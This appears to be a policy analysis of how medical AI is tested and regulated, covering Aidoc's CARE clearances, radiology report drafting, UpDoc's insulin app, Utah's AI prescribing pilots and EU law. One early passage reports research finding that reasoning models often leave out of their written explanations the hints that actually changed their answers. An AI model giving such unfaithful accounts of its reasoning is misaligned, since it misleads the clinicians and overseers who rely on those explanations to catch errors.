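*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) suggests that clinicians often miss AI errors even when they get an explanation. In the experiment, 457 hospital clinicians read written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, including chest X-rays, and identified the cause. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. An accurate model raised that by about 3 percentage points, but a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. When the biased model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer, accuracy was still about 9 points lower than without AI, and the small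 improvement over the biased model without highlighting could have been due to chance.

These were online cases, and doctors may take more care with real patients, or less because they have more to do at work. The result agrees with the mammography study in which radiologists were more likely to dismiss visible lesions that the software had not marked.

Language models add a further difficulty because they can write a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how they reached the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old, and the questions were not about patients.

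A doctor doesn't always need a faithful account of the model's reasoning. If the model recommends a drug and gives three reasons, the doctor can check them against the patient's record and the guideline. Checking the reasons works less well for catching omissions. If the model failed to account for an allergy recorded in an old note, the drug may be dangerous even if all three reasons are correct.

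The exemption's weakest point is that the maker doesn't have to test whether clinicians catch mistakes. Prenosis had to show that users could interpret its score correctly. A maker that considers its software exempt can simply provide the information a clinician would need for a review, and no regulator checks whether clinicians use that information.

### Transparency rules for health records

A separate federal regulation, issued by the Department of Health and Human Services in 2024 and known as HTI-1, applies to companies that want federal certification for their health-record systems. Starting in 2025, a company that supplies a predictive tool with such a system must give users 31 items of information about the tool, including its purpose, the data used to train it, known risks, and the results of any outside tests. The rule covers tools like Epic's sepsis model whether or not they are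 medical devices, but it sets no minimum accuracy.

In December 2025 the department proposed removing these "model card" requirements to reduce the burden on developers. Hospitals therefore can't count on the rule as a lasting substitute for FDA review.

Even a full disclosure can mislead a hospital if the developer's accuracy figures don't apply to the hospital's patients, as happened at Michigan with Epic's information sheet. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the new version on its own patients, but a small hospital may not have the staff or enough sepsis cases to do so.

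## Aidoc's CARE: one foundation model reviewed finding by finding

Most of the devices described so far perform a single task. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, so one model can power software that looks for dozens of conditions. In January 2026 the FDA cleared a product of this kind from Aidoc, the maker of the free-gas software mentioned earlier. The product is built on a foundation model called CARE (Clinical AI Reasoning Engine) and flags CT scans of the chest, abdomen or pelvis that show signs of any of 11 urgent conditions, including appendicitis, a blocked bowel and an injured spleen. Aidoc combined these 11 findings with three that the FDA had cleared earlier, so hospitals can check for all 14 in one workflow.

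### One product, eleven tests

Aidoc's predicate was its own software for flagging aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery. The company argued that the new conditions differ from aortic dissection but that each is also urgent. The predicate and the January product are both triage software, and Aidoc had also built the predicate by fine-tuning a foundation model, which means training it further for one task. The January product was therefore new mainly because it covered more conditions.

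Aidoc tested the software on stored scans from six US sites, according to the summary in the FDA file. For each condition, it used a set of 280 scans, about half of which showed the condition. Many scans were in more than one set, so the 11 tests used 1,769 different scans instead of 3,080. Three senior radiologists determined the correct answers. For each condition, Aidoc aimed for an AUC above 0.95 and for sensitivity and specificity above 80%.

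The software met these goals for all 11 conditions. The table shows three of the results and two from a second clearance a few weeks later.

| Finding | Clearance | AUC | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spleen injury | First | 1.00 | 99.3% (96.1% to 100%) | 98.6% (94.9% to 99.8%) |
| Small bowel obstruction | First | 0.974 | 95.5% (90.9% to 98.2%) | 96.0% (91.0% to 98.7%) |
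| Obstructive kidney stone | First | 0.986 | 94.0% (88.9% to 97.2%) | 96.9% (92.3% to 99.2%) |
| Collapsed lung | Second | 0.989 | 94.8% (89.5% to 97.9%) | 95.9% (91.3% to 98.5%) |
| Shoulder fracture or dislocation | Second | 0.999 | 97.8% (93.7% to 99.5%) | 99.3% (96.2% to 100%) |

These were standalone tests, so they don't show whether patients got treatment sooner. The summary lists how many scans came from each scanner manufacturer, but not how accurate the software was on each manufacturer's scans. The test for diverticulitis, an inflammation of pouches in the bowel wall, included 47 scans from Siemens machines. If half of those showed the disease, a sensitivity of 95% measured on them could be off by 9 points.

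### A certificate for a list of uses

The FDA authorized specific uses of CARE, each tested separately, but did not certify the model itself. Even if CARE can also recognize an inflamed pancreas, Aidoc may not sell it for that purpose without further authorization.

Aidoc went through the same procedure to add four findings: collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, large aortic aneurysm, and a broken or dislocated shoulder. Innolitics dates this clearance to February 26, 2026, although the letter in the FDA file is dated March 26. The predicate was again the aortic dissection software. Despite strong results on the first 11 findings, Aidoc still had to test each of the new four. It again used 280 scans per finding, 772 different scans in all.

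This caution is reasonable because a model that reliably detects a broken pelvis may still miss a small abscess. The method also lets a company add findings to its list in steps, using the same predicate and study design each time.

But all the findings depend on one foundation model. The January product's entry in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database lists no authorized predetermined change control plan. Aidoc therefore has to file again for any significant change. A new version of the model could change the results for all 15 findings in the two clearances, so a thorough review would repeat all 15 tests.

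The value of this kind of certificate depends on how well it lists the product's uses. Both files have a clear formal list, but the conclusion of each summary describes the product as software for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, which is on neither list. Aidoc probably copied that text from an earlier filing.

### False alerts add up

Aidoc put the product's overall sensitivity at 97% and its specificity at 98%, according to AuntMinnie's *Aidoc files FDA submission for multitriage device*. The software checks each scan for 11 conditions, so a scan that shows none of them has 11 chances to raise a false alert. If the errors are independent, meaning that a false alert for one condition makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least one is:

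1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.20

About 20% of such scans would raise a false alert. The estimate rises to 24% with the 11 separate specificities in the clearance file, which average slightly less than 98%.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have one of the 11 conditions. The software would correctly flag about 97 of them and wrongly flag about 180 of the other 900, so only about one in three flagged scans would show one of the conditions.

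In practice the errors are probably not independent. A scan blurred by the patient's movement might trigger several false alerts at once, and modules built on the same foundation model may share its weaknesses. The total is 22 false alerts per 100 scans however the errors are distributed, but correlation affects how many patients have one. If all the errors fell on the same scans, only 2% of scans would have false alerts, with 11 on each. If no scan had more than one, the share would be 22%. The 20% estimate is close to that maximum, so the true share is probably lower. The summary doesn't show how much lower, because it reports each finding separately.

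The product also has four alternative settings for each condition. If every condition used its strictest setting, the share of scans with a false alert would fall from 24% to about 3.5%, again assuming independence, while the average miss rate would rise from about 3% to 8%. The 3.5% is uncertain because the software raised no false alerts for seven of the conditions at this setting. Each of those tests had only 126 to 140 scans without the disease, so the true specificity could still be about 97%.

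### How the test grows with the list

As with IDx-DR, the number of diagnosed cases needed for testing grows with the number of conditions. Aidoc used about 140 per condition, so 100 conditions would take up to about 14,000. Normal scans are less of a problem because the same scan can be reused in the test for every condition. If a condition appears on only one scan in 10,000, a company would need to search about 1.4 million scans to find 140 cases.

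A longer list of findings also requires more precise tests. With 100 findings, keeping false alerts to 20% of scans would require a specificity of about 99.8% for each finding. By an approximation called the rule of three, if a test of *n* cases produces no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. Showing that false alerts for a single finding occur on fewer than 2% of disease-free scans therefore takes 150 such scans with no errors, and showing a rate below 0.2% takes 1,500.

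The FDA could add a simpler check: the maker runs the complete product on scans that show none of the conditions and counts how many raise any alert. About 400 scans would be enough to measure a 20% false-alert rate to within 4 percentage points, however many findings the product covers, without assuming that errors are independent.

### Software that drafts the whole report

Radiologists write a report on each examination, and several companies want a model to write the first draft. In March 2026, Cognita, a unit of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, received the FDA's Breakthrough designation for a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. It was reportedly the first generative AI model in radiology to receive the designation (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). In June, Aidoc announced a designation for its own drafting software,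 First Read, and the radiology company Harrison.ai followed in November.

According to the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*, the designation is for devices that could improve the treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. A company can apply at any time before it asks for authorization. If it succeeds, it gets more frequent discussions with the agency, can agree on a study design in advance and receives priority in later reviews. The device must still meet the usual standards and be authorized before the company can sell it.

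By June 30, 2026, the FDA had granted 1,320 Breakthrough designations, and 210 of those devices had been authorized. Many of the others are still in development, so this 16% is not a success rate. Aidoc's CT product, one of the 210, received its designation on August 7, 2025, five months before its clearance, according to Imaging Technology News (2026). Authorization does not always follow a clinical trial. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) notes that many designated devices go through 510(k) clearance, and that recalls have affected about one in ten of the designated devices that were authorized.

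The FDA generally cannot disclose a breakthrough designation before authorization, so the public usually learns of one from the company, which can make the designation sound broader than it is. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) reports that First Read is meant to cover more than 100 findings, but according to a footnote in Aidoc's announcement (2026), the designation covers four life-threatening findings.

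Harrison.ai's software reads the current image together with earlier images, earlier reports and the patient's history. In a pilot study, radiologists who saw its draft reports spent 49% less time on reporting, according to the company's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). In an internal test on 14 types of finding that call for action, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. Like Burhenne's 2000 estimate for mammography software, the 63% is the share of missed abnormalities that radiologists could catch with the software's help, and they may catch fewer in practice. A radiologist might delete a correct sentence, or might save time by looking less carefully at the image and miss something the draft also missed.

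*FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) reported in June that the FDA had not authorized any of these drafting tools. Some radiology practices were already using them in research studies approved by ethics boards.

### Grading free text

A draft report can mention thousands of findings and describe where each one is, how severe it is and whether it has changed. Cognita's chief executive told Palmer that testing every finding separately "would be infeasible." Researchers therefore usually ask radiologists to grade whole reports, or count the errors in them.

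Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, compared reports from five models with radiologists' reports on X-rays from 478 emergency patients in Seoul. Three chest radiologists graded every report without knowing who or what had written it. They checked for serious misses, meaning unacceptable errors that matter for the patient, and judged whether each report was usable with at most minor edits. They also checked for hallucinations, which the study defined as content that no one could derive from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier image.

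| Source of the report | Reports with a serious miss | Usable with at most minor edits | Reports with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% |
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% |

AIRead did better than the radiologists, but the comparison was not entirely fair. A national doctors' strike had increased the radiologists' workload for part of the period. The study also has two authors affiliated with Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead. The grading was meant to be blind, but the length of a report may have revealed its source, because the typical radiologist's report was 5 words long and the typical MedGemma report was 275.

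How clearly a report was written did not indicate how accurate it was. The graders rated the language of 88% of Lingshu's reports as clear, compared with 78% of the radiologists', although Lingshu had by far the most serious misses.

Lim and colleagues also checked individual findings against CT scans taken the same day. AIRead detected 87% of enlarged hearts but only 16% of cases of emphysema, a lung disease that is hard to see on X-rays. None of the five models found any of the 10 cases of miliary nodules, tiny spots scattered through the lungs that can be a sign of tuberculosis. These patients made up only 2% of the total, so missing all of them would hardly lower a model's average grade, but a separate test for miliary nodules would reveal the problem.

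*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to count errors in draft radiology reports. The system splits a draft and a radiologist's report into single findings, matches them, and looks for omissions, unsupported findings and wrong details such as "left" instead of "right". It assigns each error one of four levels of importance, depending partly on why the doctor ordered the scan. If the doctor wanted to rule out a blood clot in the lung, leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error. Radiologists who checked the system's decisions on 60 examinations agreed with 93.6% of the errors it had counted.

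When the system was used to evaluate 13 models that draft CT reports, most made more significant errors than a fixed template that describes a normal scan regardless of the image. The models reported more unsupported findings than correct ones. The template misses every disease, so its lower error count doesn't mean it would be safer. The count treats all significant errors alike, so one invented nodule offsets one correctly reported blood clot. A regulator would have to decide how many false findings are acceptable for each real one.

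Experts disagree about what counts as a serious error. To test their system, Corbière and colleagues had another language model insert errors that were meant to be clinically significant into 300 CT reports. Radiologists who compared these reports with the originals rated only 29% of the errors they found as significant. In *RadRef* (2026), two radiologists independently marked omissions in 200 chest X-ray reports. Their agreement was 0.39, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings of the reports and 0 means no relationship. A pass mark based on omissions would therefore depend heavily on who grades the reports.

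Corbière's system treats the radiologist's report as correct, so it marks a model wrong for finding a tumor the radiologist overlooked. Aidoc's triage tests used three radiologists to set the reference answer, which makes such scoring errors less likely but costs much more per case.

### How far testing by finding can stretch

Aidoc's two clearances show that the FDA can review 15 uses of a foundation model one by one. The approach could probably extend to a hundred common findings if a company can collect the cases. It works less well for draft reports, which have no fixed list of possible statements and often no agreed right answer.

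A regulator could combine the two methods by requiring separate tests for findings where a miss could be fatal and having clinicians grade a random sample of reports for everything else. But a radiologist would receive a single report in which the tested and untested findings look equally reliable, so the software would have to mark the untested ones or leave them out.

Random samples are also attractive for a general AI system such as a clinical chatbot, because the number of cases needed doesn't depend on how many tasks the system can do. By the rule of three, 3,000 randomly chosen answers without a serious error would suggest that such errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers. But a question that makes up 1 in 10,000 requests has only a 26% chance of appearing in that sample. Before release, the maker also has to guess what users will ask. Rare emergencies would still need their own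 tests, which would cover only the emergencies someone had thought to list.

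## UpDoc and Utah's prescribing pilots: conversational AI in treatment

A company can avoid testing every answer a language model might give by limiting the model to a very small role in decisions. UpDoc, a California company, did this with an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA cleared the app in December 2025. Six months later, the company announced that it was the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026).

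Utah gives AI more freedom and relies on physicians to supervise it. Since January 2026 the state has let an AI system renew prescriptions, and in October it approved another that writes new prescriptions for acne. In both pilots, physicians check fewer of the AI's decisions as the number of patients grows.

### How UpDoc sets an insulin dose

Too little insulin leaves a patient's blood sugar high, and too much can make it dangerously low. Clinicians therefore often start with a cautious dose and adjust it every few days. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how UpDoc divides this work:

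1. A clinician enters a treatment plan in a web portal. It includes the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose.
2. The patient reports blood sugar readings, meals, symptoms and the insulin they have taken. They can type the data, talk to the app's "conversation service" or connect a glucose meter.
3. A separate "clinical service" calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules, and the app gives the patient the instruction.

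An adjustment can't change the dose by more than 20% unless the clinician chooses otherwise. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

The dosing rules are deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. The language model handles only the conversation, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* discusses one of UpDoc's patents, which describes a similar design in which a language model collects specific information and passes it to a clinical algorithm.

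This design keeps the model from inventing a treatment, but the dose still depends on what the model records. If a patient reports a reading of 115 and the model records 215, the rules will calculate the dose from the wrong number. The 20% limit would keep a 20-unit dose from rising above 24 units at the next adjustment, but after four such increases the dose would be about 41 units, unless the clinician's maximum stopped it earlier. The lock, similarly, works only if the model recognizes "I feel shaky" as a symptom.

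### What the FDA reviewed

UpDoc applied on September 29, 2025, and the FDA cleared the app 85 days later. The predicate was the d-Nav System, an insulin dosing app from Hygieia. Both products calculate the next dose for adults with type 2 diabetes under a clinician's prescription. The FDA put UpDoc in class II, in a category for drug dose calculators.

The decision summary lists both clinical studies and non-clinical performance as "Not applicable." UpDoc wrote in its own summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, that "No clinical testing was performed." The non-clinical entry is misleading on its own, because the decision summary also describes software tests and studies in which patients and clinicians tried the app's critical tasks. The FDA concluded that users could operate the app without errors that would endanger patients. But the decision summary doesn't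 give the number of participants or how often the conversation service recorded something incorrectly.

It is reasonable not to require a clinical trial of the dosing rules, because a clinician chooses them, they resemble rules already in use, and a tester can check the arithmetic exactly. Similarity to d-Nav, the predicate device, is a much weaker reason to skip a trial of the conversational interface, since d-Nav's patients enter their data on a keypad. UpDoc's summary lists voice and chat among the key differences from d-Nav, but the comparison table in the FDA's decision summary lists only the supported types of insulin.

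Neither document mentions a language model or artificial intelligence. A clinic that read them would learn that patients can talk to the app, but not what kind of software responds to them. The FDA's keyword searches for its list of AI devices would also miss this device.

Researchers at Stanford had already tested voice-guided insulin dosing in a randomized trial. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (2023), Nayak and colleagues followed 32 adults with type 2 diabetes for eight weeks. Half used a voice assistant on a smart speaker, and the others received usual care. Blood sugar came under control in 13 of 16 patients with the assistant and 4 of 16 without it. The difference is 56 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of 28 to 85, so the benefit was probably real. But 16 users are far too few to reveal rare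 dosing errors, and the trial tested an earlier system than the one the FDA cleared.

### UpDoc's change plan

The FDA also authorized a predetermined change control plan, which lets UpDoc make listed changes without a new submission. The decision summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five, and UpDoc's own summary also has five.

| Category | Examples in the FDA's summary |
|---|---|
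| Default values and clinical definitions | The default blood sugar range, or which symptoms count as signs of low blood sugar |
| Insulin products | Newly approved types of insulin |
| Dosing features | Doses based on the carbohydrates in a meal |
| User interface | New layouts, or instructions in Spanish or Mandarin |
| Ways to enter data | Other glucose monitors, or voice commands |

Before UpDoc releases a change, its software must pass 100% of the automated tests of its individual parts, of how they work together, and of whether older functions still work. The dosing logic must stay deterministic, and data imported from another source must exactly match the values a patient would have entered by hand.

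A 100% pass requirement suits software that follows fixed dosing rules. If the software calculates 22 units from a given set of inputs today, it should do so tomorrow, and a single wrong answer means something is broken. A language model can respond differently when a sentence is reworded, and sometimes even when it is repeated exactly. Passing every test in a fixed set of conversations therefore gives less assurance about how the model will respond in the next one.

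The plan treats adding a language as a change to the user interface. For an app with buttons, that mostly means checking the translation, but a conversational service also requires checking whether the software understands numbers and symptoms as well in Mandarin as in English. The plan requires UpDoc to assess whether a change calls for new user testing, though the public summaries don't include an accuracy target for conversations in a new language.

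None of the five categories mentions replacing the language model. The full plan may cover it, but the summaries suggest that UpDoc would have to decide for itself whether a new model required a new 510(k). It could document the replacement internally, arguing that the dosing rules hadn't changed. That argument would be weak if the new model recorded more readings incorrectly, but UpDoc would discover the extra errors only if it tested for them.

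Such a test would be fairly simple, because a blood sugar reading has a right answer. UpDoc could play both models recordings of patients with different accents and compare the numbers each model logs. The test should also include vague descriptions of symptoms, because that is where a failure to lock the app could do the most harm.

### Utah's legal waiver

Utah normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In 2024 the state legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. The office's first agreement on prescriptions was with Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service.

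Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's AI authorize a pharmacist to renew a patient's existing prescription. The state's licensing division agreed not to treat this as unlicensed practice or discipline physicians merely because their names appear on renewals the AI issued. The waiver lasts 12 months, with one possible extension, and either the office or Doctronic can end it at any time. It doesn't waive federal law or stop injured patients from suing.

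A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. If the answers fit its guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. Otherwise it refers the case to a physician. The AI is not allowed to change a dose, start a new treatment or renew a controlled substance.

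Nolla Health's pilot goes further in one respect, because its AI writes first prescriptions. With a renewal, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, but Nolla's AI has no earlier decision to rely on. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the service treats acne and starts at $4.99 a month. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and a wrong acne cream will usually do less harm than a wrong heart drug.

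Other companies have followed. Legion Health has a pilot for renewing psychiatric prescriptions, limited to stable patients who already have a treatment plan, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. By October, the program also included August AI, and two Utah health systems had signed on, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

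### The drug list and the missing records

Doctronic's list has about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes injected drugs, controlled substances, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory tests. Doctors and pharmacists who reviewed the list for the state had several riskier drugs removed before launch.

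The memorandum, written four months into the pilot, shows how hard it is to draw up a safe list. The office proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. It also proposed screening questions and current laboratory results for patients taking apixaban and two other anti-clotting drugs, and a blood test for those taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. These proposals are hard to reconcile with the claim that the list already excluded drugs needing routine tests.

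The office mainly considered whether to require the AI to review a patient's medical record. Pharmacy data show which drugs a patient has collected, but not whether their kidneys have deteriorated or a doctor has recently stopped a drug. The office acknowledged that such gaps matter most in long-term treatment, which Doctronic's AI handles. It still recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit.

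The office gave three reasons. The drug list already left out most of the drugs for which a full record would matter. Many ordinary renewals also rely on limited information, and Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill without a doctor's authorization. The pilot would also produce useful data, including data on why patients don't share their records. The comparison with pharmacists is weak, because an emergency refill covers a short gap until a patient can reach their doctor, while an AI service could become a patient's usual way of getting a drug. The office made a better point when it argued that a strict requirement could shut out some of the patients who most need the service. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider.

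### What a clean record shows

Both companies' physicians start by approving every prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second stage, they review every decision after the AI has issued the prescription, and in the third, they check only a sample. Nolla moves to the second stage after 100 patients and to the third after 500. Doctronic's agreement sets these thresholds at 250 and 1,250 patients, and in the third stage physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

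Suppose the AI makes a serious error for a share *p* of patients. If the errors are independent, the chance that none occurs among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which also applied to Aidoc's tests without false alerts.

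| Patients reviewed without a serious error | What changes at this point | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors per 10,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla stops reviewing before issue | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | Doctronic stops reviewing before issue | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | Nolla starts reviewing only a sample | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | Doctronic starts reviewing only a sample | 0.24% | 24 |

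The true rate may be far below the bound, but the reviews can't show that. If Nolla's AI made a serious error for 1% of patients, it would still have a 37% chance of making none among the first 100. The AI would then make about four serious errors among the next 400 patients, whose prescriptions a physician sees only after the AI has issued them. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of no serious errors among all 500 patients is 61%.

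An upper bound of 0.6% on prescribing errors may be acceptable for acne creams, because a doctor can usually correct a mistake later. For a drug that prevents strokes, an error rate of 0.6% could mean dangerous prescriptions for 60 in every 10,000 patients.

The calculation also assumes that physicians notice every serious error. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians often followed a biased model, and a physician approving a long queue of AI decisions might do the same. If reviewers catch only half of the serious errors, the bounds double to 6% after 100 patients and 1.2% after 500.

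Doctronic's numbers also combine many drugs. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, the average is little more than one patient per drug, so the first stage could end before the AI has handled some of them. The agreement sets the threshold at the first 250 patients in total, but Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes it as the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. Counting by class would be much safer, because a clean record would then put an upper bound of about 1.2% on the error rate in every class.

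Sampling makes rare errors even harder to find. If the AI makes 10 serious errors in 10,000 renewals, a random 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample has a 65% chance. Reports from patients and pharmacists may reveal others, but an inappropriate renewal can look like any other until the patient becomes ill.

Doctronic's agreement lists measures for each stage, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't set levels the company must reach before moving on. The FDA asks makers to set pass marks in advance in a change control plan, and Utah could ask for the same. Utah could also decide beforehand how a serious error would affect the schedule. After one such error in 500 patients, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.95%, compared with 0.6% after none, so continuing without more reviews would mean accepting weaker assurance.

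### Results and objections

The state published a status report about three months after Doctronic's launch. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with reviewing clinicians as none, minor or minor-to-moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

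Physicians were still approving every renewal at that point, so the report provides little evidence of how the AI would perform without them. It also omits the number of renewals reviewed, which readers would need to calculate an upper bound. The office had no robust evidence of benefits and planned to measure most of them in later stages.

In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits that compared its AI with clinicians. The treatment plans agreed in 99.2% of cases, and the study found no hallucinations, though by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study. Urgent care also differs from renewing prescriptions, because urgent-care patients arrive with a new complaint, while a renewal may depend on a slow change that the patient hasn't noticed.

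The sharpest criticism came from a state body, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026). In a letter of April 20, the board recommended suspending the pilot immediately and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch. Its members, mostly physicians, argued that each refill is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and ask whether the drug still works.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. This is a good answer about the first stage, but the board was concerned about AI replacing a physician's judgment, which the later stages are meant to test. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer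 group, similarly warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous."

The pilot also has no comparison group. Physicians make mistakes with refills too, and patients who can't get a refill may stop taking a drug they need. Even a serious error rate of 0.5% might be an improvement if usual care did worse, but Doctronic's plan doesn't include measuring errors in usual care. A trial that randomly assigned patients to the AI or to usual care could compare harmful renewals and missed doses between the two groups.

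The state corrected one weakness in its first agreement. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the damages limit for renewals. Its later contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company from disclaiming liability for physical or medical harm from the AI's output.

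### Does the FDA have authority over the pilots?

Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that states regulate the practice of medicine and the FDA regulates devices. Utah has treated the AI mainly as a matter of professional licensing, and some people want to go further and license AI the way states license clinicians. But software can perform a clinician's task and still be a device. Doctronic's AI decides whether a patient should continue treatment for a disease, which appears to fit the legal definition of a device.

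Doctronic would have difficulty claiming the exemption for clinical decision support, because it covers only software for professionals. Its AI talks to patients, and in the later stages it sends renewals to pharmacies before any physician has seen them. A pharmacist can question a renewal, but the agreement doesn't require pharmacists to repeat the AI's assessment.

Utah's waiver of its own rules doesn't settle whether AI programs can legally handle prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that federal law technically doesn't allow this either, but that the FDA had signaled it didn't plan to intervene. The agency could change its mind, so the companies have no lasting permission.

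The result is inconsistent. UpDoc went through FDA review for an app that applies a clinician's dosing rules to one kind of drug. Doctronic's AI can renew about 190 drugs without that review, including glipizide, a diabetes pill that can also cause dangerously low blood sugar.

### Limits before release or supervision afterwards

The FDA could clear UpDoc quickly because a clinician sets the treatment and fixed rules calculate the dose. Much of the product's safety therefore doesn't depend on how well the language model reasons. The same design would not work for a chatbot that must choose a diagnosis or a drug, since nobody could write all the rules in advance. DHInsights reported a law firm's view that separating the conversation from the clinical decisions seems to make such software easier to validate.

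Utah's approach can accommodate a more autonomous system, and it produces evidence from real patients, which UpDoc's clearance file lacks. But patients bear the risk while the state collects that evidence, and the safeguards are scheduled to loosen before it can support more than modest conclusions about rare errors. The two approaches could work together. UpDoc's staff could check the readings recorded in conversation against patients' meters, and 3,000 comparisons without an error would suggest an error rate below 1 in 1,000. Utah could limit each pilot to drugs with enough reviewed cases and add others as the evidence grows.

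Updates are a problem for Utah too. Doctronic plans to use clinical outcomes to train its AI further, but the agreement doesn't require physicians to restart their reviews when the model changes. A clean record from 1,250 patients applies only to the versions used to treat them, and a new model could make different mistakes.

The state could return a pilot to full review after every major update, but a company that replaced its model monthly might then never leave the first stage. A less burdensome option is to run stored cases through the new model and have physicians examine the ones where its decision differs. That would catch some new errors, but stored conversations don't include what patients would have told a model that asked different questions. Digital Diagnostics had the same difficulty when it tested a new image-quality algorithm on stored photographs.

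## European law: separate rules for the device and the model

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), private certifiers review most AI imaging products before sale. The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for the AI in those products and sets separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models. The AI Act's requirements for devices were due to apply from August 2027, but lawmakers have delayed them by a year and may still drop most of them.

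### How an imaging product gets its certificate

As in the United States, software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The MDR's Rule 11 classifies it by the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a decision based on it could lead to serious harm or surgery, and in class III if the result could be death or irreversible harm. Most other software is in class I, and its maker can declare without outside review that it complies.

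Products in the higher classes need a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company that a member state has designated for this work. The maker chooses and pays the notified body. The EU tightened its control of notified bodies after a French company, PIP, sold certified breast implants filled with industrial silicone.

The notified body audits the maker's quality system and examines the evidence that the product works. For classes IIa and IIb, it examines the files of a sample of the maker's products. A certified product gets the CE mark and can go on sale throughout the EU. The certificate lasts at most five years, whereas a 510(k) clearance has no expiry date.

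Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained a class IIb certificate in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Outsiders have little information for judging such a decision, because the MDR requires a public summary of the evidence only for implants and class III devices. The FDA usually publishes a summary for each clearance.

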